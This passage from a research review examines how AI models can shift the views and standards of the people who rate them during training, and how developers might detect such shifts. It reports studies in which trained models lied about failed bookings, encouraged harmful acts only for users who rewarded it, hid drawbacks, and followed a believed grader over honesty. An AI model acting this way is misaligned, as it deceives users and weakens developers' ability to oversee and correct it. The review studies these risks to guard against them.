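These judges were no more accurate than the rest, but the study's design made that likely. The altered side told the truth half the time, so resisting it would prevent some mistakes and cause others.

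Judges' confidence didn't predict their accuracy in this study. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the altered argument. But judges as a whole picked the real culprit in only about 52% of debates, which suggests that almost all of them were guessing and left little accuracy for confidence to predict.

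None of these studies fully tests whether people can tell a justified change of mind from an unjustified one. Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues didn't record what people believed beforehand, so they can't identify who changed. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who stayed wrong became 20 points more confident with a single adviser, compared with 10 after debate, but these judges kept their answer. Carro and colleagues report confidence for whole groups, without separating judges who changed for the better from those who changed for the worse. Researchers could make that comparison with existing data. They could also ask judges who switched whether they thought their new answer was better. Neither of the two studies that recorded earlier beliefs asked this.

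### Questions without an answer key

All of these measurements require a known answer, and disputes about values have no agreed answer. Suppose a rater's support for a higher minimum wage goes from 30 to 55 on a 100-point scale. Part of the change may rest on a claim about how many jobs the increase would eliminate, which a developer could check against the research. The rest may come from caring more about the incomes of low-paid workers and less about prices in shops. People who agree on every fact can weigh these differently, so nobody can score the new weighting as a correction or a mistake.

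Carro and colleagues note that a debate about a subjective question could reveal whether judges' beliefs had shifted. They left such questions out of their study because a shift would not necessarily mean better judgement or better feedback for training. An earlier study of debate on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), measured how persuasive the debaters were instead of how accurate the judges became. It also used AI judges, so it can't show how people would respond.

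Checking the facts behind a rater's change of values helps, but it would not reveal that the rater had heard only the true facts that favour one side. A model's good record on factual questions does not rule out bias either, because a model that is accurate about chemistry or history may still favour one side on taxation.

Raters' standards for a good answer have the same problem. If a rater comes to prefer cautious answers to direct ones, a developer can test whether the new preference leads the rater to choose more wrong answers on factual questions. When both answers are correct and differ only in how much they hedge, the developer has to decide whether to use the standard the rater started with or the one acquired on the job.

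## Training a model on people whose views it shifts

The usual mathematics of training gives each person a single, fixed reward function, so it can't help a developer choose between a rater's old and new standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when that function can change, including through the AI system's own actions.

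### A judge who can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI system can take, rules for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person scores a step. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the state:

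(state, θ) + action → (new state, new θ)

For a rater, the state is the conversation so far, an action is an answer, and R_θ gives the score the rater would assign that answer today. A week later, θ may have changed, and the rater may score the same answer differently.

In this model, a system influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This is almost the same comparison as the induced shift, and it also includes unintended changes.

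The main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories and scores the experience at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the system adds up the score Bob gives at each step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert Bob, and he will rate it highly afterwards.

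The same rule can override a preference the person never loses. In another example, someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score the two at 25 and 20, so they still prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The total is higher because the influence raised both of their scores. Having raters compare two answers avoids this problem, since adding 20 to both scores doesn't change which answer wins. The problem remains with thumbs-up ratings, and comparisons don't help with someone like Bob, whose preference has reversed.

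### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system when the person's standard may change.

| Whose standard scores each step | Name of the objective | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The one the person started with | Initial reward | Holds people to views they might have good reason to give up |
| The one held at that step | Real-time reward | Rewards turning the person into an easier judge |
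| The one held at that step, ignoring all later steps | Myopic reward | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| The one held at the end | Final reward | Ignores any objection the person had before the influence |
| The one the person would have held without the system | Natural shifts reward | Can't help people improve on that standard, and may still influence them |
| The one held at that step, with all influence forbidden | Constrained real-time reward | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
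| One the designers select as correct | Privileged reward | Requires the designers to know which standard is correct |
| Every standard the person could come to hold | ParetoUD | Often permits only inaction |

A developer could try to keep a model's influence out of its training by optimising for initial reward, which could mean fitting a reward model to the first week's judgements and never updating it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist in the first week, the system will act to keep him one. A fixed standard also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry. He comes to hate it, at −10 points per step by his new standard, but the system keeps pushing because poetry still scores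 well by his old one.

Final reward is worse. The system can show Bob a single conspiracy theory, ask for his opinion afterwards and collect +100.

The two objectives based on an uninfluenced person come closest to using Y(0), the view a rater would have held without the model. Y(0) is hard to measure, and it isn't always the better standard. For a rater who would have gone on believing that antibiotics cure colds, the standard would be that false belief. If the developer instead forbids all influence, the model can't correct the rater. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system under that rule can't do anything.

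ParetoUD is meant to allow some influence without deciding which standard is right. The system may act only if every standard the person could come to hold rates the outcome at least as highly as inaction. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would rather have chosen something than stayed stuck, so the system may encourage either one. It is not allowed to influence Bob, because the original Bob objects.

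None of the eight works well in every example, and a better formula may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case has the same mathematical structure as one in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person into a more energetic frame of mind. Many people would welcome the trainer's influence but object to the influence in Bob's case, so a developer can't decide which kind to allow from the scores alone. The examples are also deliberately tiny, and they assume that the developer knows every reward function and how it changes, whereas real developers know much less.

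### How far ahead training looks

Which kinds of influence increase the system's reward depends on its horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it counts that reward. With a longer horizon, later gains can make up for an early loss, as when converting Bob yields more total reward only at the third step. The system can also benefit from slower kinds of influence, such as gradually teaching someone a complicated idea. For a simplified setting with two reward functions and no randomness, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always favours a permanent influence if the horizon is long enough and the influence raises the person's long-run average score above anything the system could achieve without it.

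But a longer horizon can also reveal delayed harms. A system that optimizes only for the next click keeps serving clickbait, even though clickbait later leaves users disillusioned. A system with a longer horizon stops serving it because the later disillusionment counts against it. This was one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons.

Standard RLHF rewards each answer only for its own score, not for making the rater friendlier to later answers. This removes much of the incentive to influence the rater over time. Some incentive remains within each answer, because the rater scores it after reading to the end, so an answer can score well by changing the rater's views along the way. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to myopic reward if each answer counts as a step, and to final reward if each token does.

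Retraining can make a system act as if it were planning further ahead, without its developers noticing. Suppose a video site picks each recommendation by how long it expects the whole viewing session to last. That length depends partly on what the site recommends next, so each time the developers retrain the system on new sessions, its predictions better reflect the effects of its own later choices. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining eventually makes the system behave as if it were planning the entire session. The same could happen to a chatbot if its developer scored each answer by whether the user was still a subscriber a month later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could likewise reward slower forms of influence.

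Immediate ratings of single answers avoid this problem, but raters still bring whatever views they have absorbed from the model to the next round, and their ratings then train the next reward model.

### A rater and a model that move towards each other

An invented example shows how this can add up. Suppose views are points on a number line, and the rater starts at 0 and the model at 10. In each round, the rater reads the model's answers and moves 10% of the way towards the model. The developer then trains the model on the rater's new judgements, which moves the model halfway towards the rater.

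In the first round, the rater goes from 0 to 1 and the model from 10 to 5.5. The remaining gap is 4.5, so in the second round the rater moves by 0.45, to 1.45, and the model drops to about 3.5. Each round leaves 45% of the previous gap (0.9 × 0.5), and the rater's total movement is:

1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8

The model and the rater both end up at about 1.8. They agree completely, but the developer set out to match the rater's original view, which was 0.

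Where the rater and the model settle depends on how fast each one moves. If training closed 90% of the gap each round instead of 50%, both would settle at 1.1, and if it closed only 10%, they would settle at 5.3. If training closed 50% but the rater moved only 1% of the way toward the model each round, they would settle at 0.2, which a developer could reasonably ignore.

Now suppose training overshoots and aims at 1.5 times the rater's view. This might happen, since the neural network trained on people's judgements of faces exaggerated their slight lean, and writers often preferred AI paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they were.

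| Rounds completed | Rater (training aims at rater's view) | Model (training aims at rater's view) | Rater (training aims at 1.5 times rater's view) | Model (training aims at 1.5 times rater's view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

With the overshoot, the model's and rater's views never settle. After the first few rounds, both grow by about 4% a round, and the model's view stays at roughly 1.4 times the rater's. In this example, any target above the rater's own view keeps both views growing, although a target of 1.1 times the rater's view produces growth of only 0.9% a round.

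A developer might check for trouble by asking the rater, "Do you agree with the model?" When training aims at the rater's own view, the gap between rater and model falls from 10 points to 0.2 in five rounds, so the rater will say yes with growing conviction, and the developer will conclude that training is working. When training overshoots the rater's view, the gap falls from 10 points to 1.0 by the fifth round and is 1.1 at the tenth. The rater would probably give the same answer in both rounds, even though their own view moved from 2.0 to 2.5 in between. Much later, the rater might say that the model goes a little too far, but this would describe the model's view, not their own. If they like answers somewhat stronger than their own opinion, they may not even say that. The question fails because it compares the rater's current view with the model's, when both have moved, and leaves out the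 rater's original view of 0.

Outside influences could stop or reverse the shift. Suppose that in every round, before the developer retrains the model, news and conversations with friends pull the rater 5% of the way back to 0. This is just enough to stop the growth caused by the overshoot. Without the overshoot, it eventually brings both the rater and the model back to 0. Some pull of this kind is plausible because much of the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off within months, but a rater who reads the model's output every working day leaves less time for this to happen. Hiring more raters would not provide the same protection, since people who read the same model's output would shift together.

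*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) develops a more complex, Bayesian model of a loop between language models and a population of users. It predicts that the loop entrenches existing beliefs, makes them less diverse and can lock in false ones. The paper also presents real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' existing beliefs, which is different from shifting them to new ones.

### Drift and rewarded influence

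In the number-line example, training fits the model to the rater's latest view, and the rater moves as a side effect. This is drift, because training never rewards the model for moving the rater. Influence is rewarded when training favours an answer because of its effect on the rater, as in Bob's case. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether training would have favoured the same answers if the rater's views couldn't move. If so, the influence was drift.

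Rewarded influence and drift need different remedies. Scoring one answer at a time can reduce rewarded influence, but it does nothing about drift. Drift can also turn into rewarded influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls incentives hidden when a system behaves as if they did not exist, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training set-up can reveal them. A developer might reveal them unintentionally by switching from rating single answers to rewarding a month of satisfaction.

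In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on how readily a model can learn ways to win approval during training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. They retrained it after each batch of conversations until the ratings stopped improving. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been through safety training and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

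Most of what the model learned didn't require changing anyone's views. It encouraged users who already wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme. When the user couldn't see that a booking had failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through.

In the case closest to rewarded influence, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

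The harmful behaviour could also be selective. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings and backfired in others. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

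These users were all simulated, so the results show what training does with exploitable feedback, not how much of it real people give. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can only learn what works on average. Annotators who write their own prompts lose some of this protection, because the prompts can reveal something about them.

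*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides a milder example from real users. The researchers trained a model to write the kind of messages that had attracted "love" reactions. Many of those messages were friendly farewells, and the most aggressively trained version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!". The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model had found an easy way to please people, but nothing suggests that it changed their preferences.

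### When a shift in raters reverses the effect of training

The raters' own preferences determine whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues give a condition for this when a user has a false belief and each possible answer either endorses or corrects it. If training is weak, the change in the share of endorsing answers is approximately:

change ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × (average score of endorsing answers − average score of correcting answers)

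Here k is the strength of the optimisation and p is the share of answers that endorse the mistake before training. Suppose k is 0.2 and endorsing answers score 0.5 higher on average than the others. Training then adds about 2.1 percentage points to p if the model starts by endorsing the mistake 30% of the time, but only about 0.1 points if it starts at 1%. A model that is already confident of the facts is therefore fairly safe from weak training of this kind.

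The difference in average scores comes from comparisons between endorsing and correcting answers, in which strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose raters compare one endorsing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the endorsing answer to each of nine mediocre corrections 55% of the time, but to the tenth, which is excellent, only 5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, each 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.20, and the 95% preference for the excellent correction corresponds to 2.94 in the other direction. The corrections therefore score 0.11 higher on average, so training reduces sycophancy even though raters usually prefer the endorsing answer in nine of the ten comparisons.

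A modest change in the raters could reverse this. If they came to share some of the user's misconception and preferred the excellent correction only 70% of the time, its advantage would shrink to 0.85. The endorsing answer would then score 0.10 higher than the average correction, and training would start to increase sycophancy even though the developer had changed nothing.

Shapira and colleagues treat raters' preferences as fixed, so this reversal extends their analysis and is not one of their findings. They suggest that raters may share the user's misconception, and may also simply like answers that seem supportive. If shared misconceptions are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. Separate raters would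 help less if the model had already spread the misconception to them.

The proposed remedy is to lower the score of any answer that endorses a false belief by just enough to keep training from making such answers more common. This requires a reliable way to detect endorsement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. Developers whose own views had shifted could also misjudge which beliefs are false.

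### Models that follow the grader

The process described so far works even if the model has no concept of a judge, because training selects whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about the grader, the process that scores their work. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

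The researchers separated the two by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

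They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader against its developers much more strongly. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any invented documents, so the larger effect came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well. Tests of harmless coding style choices showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or leadership, while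 its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about what its grader rewards, but not that the model tries to change what the grader rewards. The grader in these documents was an automated process for scoring code, which can't be persuaded, and the experiment changed the model's beliefs about the grader without changing the grader. If a model treated human raters the same way, it would presumably follow their standards as those standards drifted, even if it understood that the developer had wanted the original ones.

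None of these experiments followed real raters through successive rounds of training, so nobody knows how far raters' views shift in a round or whether training rewards the model for shifting them. Researchers could find out by training one model on ratings of single answers and another on the same raters' approval over a month. They would then give each model to a new group of people and compare both groups with a third that used neither. Any shift in the single-answer group relative to the third would show how much a model influences people when training can't reward it for raising later ratings. If the other model shifted its readers further towards views that raised its ratings, that would suggest training had rewarded the influence.

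## Detecting a shift without relying on the rater's report

An experiment that compares groups using different models can detect a shift in views without asking people whether their views changed. It needs only their judgements, which raters already supply. Developers could build similar comparisons into ordinary rating work, though no method would catch everything.

### Recording views before the first answer

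The simplest precaution is to ask raters for their views before they read any of the model's output. A developer could ask for their opinions on the subjects they will cover and have them judge a fixed set of answer pairs, which would reveal standards that few raters could put into words. Repeating both in the sixth week would show how far each rater's answers had moved, without relying on the rater's memory.

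That movement would reflect news and practice as well as the model. Asking early might also affect the later answers. Jakesch and colleagues left out a baseline question for this reason, but the risk may be small. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that questioning the same people twice gave much the same results as comparing separate groups, with more precision, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear systems. A developer who is still worried could question a random half of the raters at the start and all of them at the end, then check whether the early questions changed the later answers. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) analyses a similar design that randomizes whether people answer background questions before or after a treatment.

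### Random assignment and the number of raters it takes

Random assignment controls for the effects of news and practice, but the shifts it can detect depend on what the comparison group reads. Suppose one group rates model A, another rates model B, and both models write long answers full of headings. If both groups come to like such answers, their final judgements will match and the developer will see no shift. A third group that rated answers written by people could reveal it. Many persuasion experiments include a group that receives no message, which *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as a way to measure how attitudes drift by themselves. But raters with nothing to read would have no work to do, so comparing them with working raters would mix the model's influence with the effects of the work.

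The smaller the shift, the more raters a developer needs to detect it. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for comparing the means of two equal groups:

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true shift, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of experiments in which there is no shift, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d. Because d is squared, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many raters.

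Recording raters' views at the start reduces the number of raters needed, because the developer can then adjust for differences between raters that existed before the work began. If the starting and final views have a correlation of r, the developer needs 1 − r² times as many raters, or 51% as many when r is 0.7.

| True shift, in standard deviations | A measured shift of about this size | Raters per group, final views only | Raters per group, with a baseline correlated 0.7 |
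|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | Eight weeks with the covert chatbot on basic income | 13,600 | 6,900 |
| 0.1 | Three weeks after paid chats with a slanted chatbot about social media | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.168 | Immediately after those chats | 560 | 280 |
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation | 120 | 62 |
| 0.5 | None of these | 63 | 32 |

A developer with 100 raters could therefore detect a large shift but would probably miss one like the covert chatbot's. The number of raters needed also depends on how the developer uses the baseline. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* shows that subtracting each rater's starting view from their final one takes 2(1 − r) times as many raters as ignoring the baseline, where r is the correlation between the two views. That is 60% as many with a correlation of 0.7, but 140% as many with a correlation of 0.3, in which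 case the developer would do better to ignore the baseline.

The formula also treats raters as independent, although many work in teams that share managers, schedules and guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the cost with a workforce of 1,000 in clusters of 200. If the correlation between judgements within a cluster is 0.1, each cluster provides much less information than 200 separate people would:

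effective number of raters = 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The 0.1 is their assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The problem would be serious if a developer gave model A to one vendor's whole team and model B to another's. Randomising individuals within each team largely avoids it, because each model then has raters from every team.

### Why the individual rater stays hidden

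A comparison between groups can reliably detect an average shift and still be useless for identifying which raters moved. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and the correlation between starting and final views is again 0.7. A developer can predict each rater's final view from their starting one, but the typical error is 25 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 18 points. Roughly 95% of the raters the model never influenced would end up within 35 points of their predicted view, so a rater whom the model moved by 12.5 points, half a standard deviation, would not stand out. Two groups of about 32 raters each would usually be enough to detect an average shift of the same size.

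Random assignment can sometimes reveal shifts that cancel out in the average. If half the raters moved up by 10 points and half moved down by 10, the standard deviation of their views would rise from 25 to about 27. Detecting that difference would take roughly 1,400 raters per group, and the developer still wouldn't know which raters had moved which way.

### Fresh raters and hidden repeats

A developer can also recruit new raters in the sixth week and have them judge the same pairs as the experienced raters. If the new raters prefer short answers and the experienced raters prefer long ones, six weeks of work may have changed the experienced raters. The difference could also arise because raters who disliked the model's style left, or because the developer recruited a different kind of person the second time. Recruiting everyone at once and choosing at random who starts six weeks later would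 make the two groups comparable, provided few people dropped out. This comparison measures the effect of the whole job, including practice and fatigue, so isolating the model's influence still requires a group that did the same work with other answers.

Another check is to show raters some pairs they have already judged. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't recall their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a project that costs $5,000.

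When raters relabel items, the direction of their changes is more informative than the number. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats. One changed 19 labels, but three changes were into the category "annoying" and four were out of it, which looks like noise. The other changed 13, with two into "annoying" and none out. This annotator also labelled the two batches on different days, and their share of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. That could be a change of standard, but two changed labels are too few to confirm it.

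Repeating an item within a single session also misses any shift that happened before the session. A rater whose standards changed last month will judge both copies by the new standards and appear consistent.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

Having raters judge old answers after a delay can reveal influence that fades. Less than half of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, so raters who spent a month away might come closer to their original standards. That could also happen because they forgot a good argument. A delay wouldn't reveal influence that lasts, and it works poorly for raters who keep reading the model's output in the meantime.

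Showing people how things turned out gives them new information as well as time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people who shopped in a simulated store. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, but had to ask a chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item or return it.

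The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A larger AI model supplied both kinds of feedback, so the people in the store were testing the finished chatbots, not training them.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
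| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings did not detectably correlate with how well the decision served the shopper. The later drop in ratings may understate the problem, because people who bought nothing received no new information before rating again.

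Real consequences can take years to appear, and letting raters suffer them could be unethical, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them during training. The simulation need not be perfectly accurate. A rater who has just read an answer judges it by the outcome they expect, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. If a separate process simulates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, exaggeration can't improve the outcome the rater sees. They acknowledge that more complicated situations would need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

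Hindsight can correct a false expectation, but it helps less when the model has changed what someone wants. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that a user's preferences stay fixed. A chatbot that persuaded shoppers they had never needed 8K resolution could get high ratings both before and after the purchase. The experiment ruled this out by assigning each shopper a requirement. Hindsight would often also miss a change in a rater's standards for a good answer.

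### Raters who had no view to begin with

The methods above are easiest to interpret if each rater started with a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters didn't, and distinguish two main ways this can happen. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Converse (1964), who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People assemble a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it partly reflects their values but can change with the wording of the question.

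The researchers propose four tests of consistency, in which a rater judges the same item at different times, equivalent items worded differently, the same two answers in the opposite order, or several items that involve the same value. They applied the first two tests to public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' replies, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which someone had rated identical replies at least 15 points apart, the researchers judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These shares apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent, and the categories depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

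In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average ratings of those two prompts differed by about 15 points, so some of this may reflect a difference that raters as a group saw and the researchers didn't, rather than inconsistency.

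According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points. The abstract mentions two datasets, but this analysis used only PluriHarms. The 13 points are the gap in average ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix lists 17 reversals when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did.

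The filter compared how much an annotator's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. It did not compare repeated ratings. An annotator who carefully separated mild privacy problems from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

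Consistency filters can also mislead a developer when the model influences its raters. Someone who learned something and changed their mind between the first rating and the repeat will look unreliable, and the developer may discard their labels. A model can also make raters more consistent by giving them a preference they didn't have before. A rater who doesn't care about formatting and chooses at random will repeat a choice half the time. If exposure to the model's style leads that rater to choose the answer with headings 90% of the time, they will repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The labels would look more reliable to the developer, although the preference came from the model. A randomised comparison would still detect this shift, because the control group would keep choosing at random, but the developer would have no original preference to restore.

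### How instability limits what a developer can detect

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat a choice between two chatbot answers. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so not every change was a reversal. These figures are rough because there were only ten participants.

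Suppose uninfluenced raters change 32% of their choices on a second look, with each change equally likely to go towards the model's style or away from it. The table shows how lopsided the changes must be before a developer can rule out chance at the 5% level.

| Repeated choices | Changes expected without any influence | Changes that must go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 20, from one rater | 6 | All 6 |
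| 100, from one rater | 32 | 23 |
| 2,000, from 100 raters | 640 | 346 |

With 20 repeats, a developer could detect a shift in a single rater only if every change went in the same direction. With 100 raters, a developer could detect one if 54% of the changes did. Because ratings are unstable, a developer using a given number of repeats can detect only shifts above a certain size, and that size is much larger for one person than for a group.

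Fluctuations in raters' views also make baselines less useful. If the correlation between the starting and final answers is only 0.4, recording a baseline reduces the number of raters needed by 16%, compared with 49% at a correlation of 0.7. Averaging many judgements per rater helps, because random fluctuations partly cancel out. Dropping close calls also helps, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on pairs for which people had a strong preference. But a small change in standards would reverse close calls first, so dropping them makes a small shift harder to detect.

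### Tired, distressed or differently trained raters

Even a clear change in one direction may have nothing to do with the model's views, because fatigue can also change how people rate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in their training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the annotators. A tired rater who keeps choosing the longer answer could look like someone who has come to prefer long answers.

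Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress could have a similar effect. Raters who spend weeks on prompts about abuse or self-harm might increasingly prefer answers that begin with reassurance and delay practical advice. This is a hypothesis, and most of the public evidence about distress comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot answers. Raters could also learn to expect reassurance from a model that habitually offers it, so we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether distress or the model was responsible.

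To tell whether distress or the model made raters prefer reassurance more, a developer could randomly assign some raters fewer distressing prompts than usual and, independently, assign half of each group a model that reassures less. If the preference grew only among raters with more distressing prompts, regardless of model, distress would be the likelier cause. If it grew only among raters with the more reassuring model, regardless of prompts, the model would be the likelier cause. Reducing some raters' exposure also avoids the ethical problem of distressing people for an experiment. To check for fatigue, it may be enough to compare raters' judgements before and after a few days off, since tiredness should fade faster than a settled change in standards.

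Instructions can also change raters' preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone how many points each event in a delivery game was worth and had them compare routes. They trained some participants to compare the points earned along each route, and others to judge how far each route departed from the best possible decisions. With ten people per group, both kinds of training significantly changed which routes people preferred, although the value of every event stayed the same.

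Changing the question alone had a smaller effect. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" and nine others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second group's choices fit the points earned along the route slightly better, a statistically significant difference. A third wording, about better decision-making, had no significant effect. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another. Training in the simpler rule carried over, but training in the harder one did not, possibly because it tired people out.

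If a developer revises the rating guidelines in the third week, raters may start answering differently, and the developer could mistake this for a change in the raters' values. It would help to keep a dated record of every revision and to give every group the same instructions at the same time. Differences between raters of two models would then mostly reflect the models, unless one model's answers are also more tiring or upsetting to read.

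### Which earlier view counts as the original

Many raters have probably used chatbots before their first day, so a baseline recorded then may already include some AI influence. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had to have used ChatGPT already, because the study drew its prompts from their accounts. People who have never used a chatbot are hard to find and may differ from everyone else in other ways.

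Random assignment still works with raters who already use chatbots, but it measures only what the assigned model adds to their earlier exposure. The control group may also keep using chatbots at home. If the assigned model shifts its raters by 5 points, and private use shifts the control group by 3 points in the same direction, the comparison will show a shift of only 2 points. Asking raters which chatbots they use would help a developer judge how serious this problem is, but a ban on private use might be hard to enforce.

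The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the measured shift. Suppose raters' average support for a policy was 40 before they ever used a chatbot, 48 on their first day of work and 55 after six weeks, while a control group that also started at 48 ended at 50. The raters' support rose 15 points from the earliest measurement and 7 from the first day, which is 5 points more than the control group's rose over the same period. Only the 5-point difference estimates the model's effect during the contract. Knowing that effect doesn't determine which view the developer should train on, and none of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives settles that choice.

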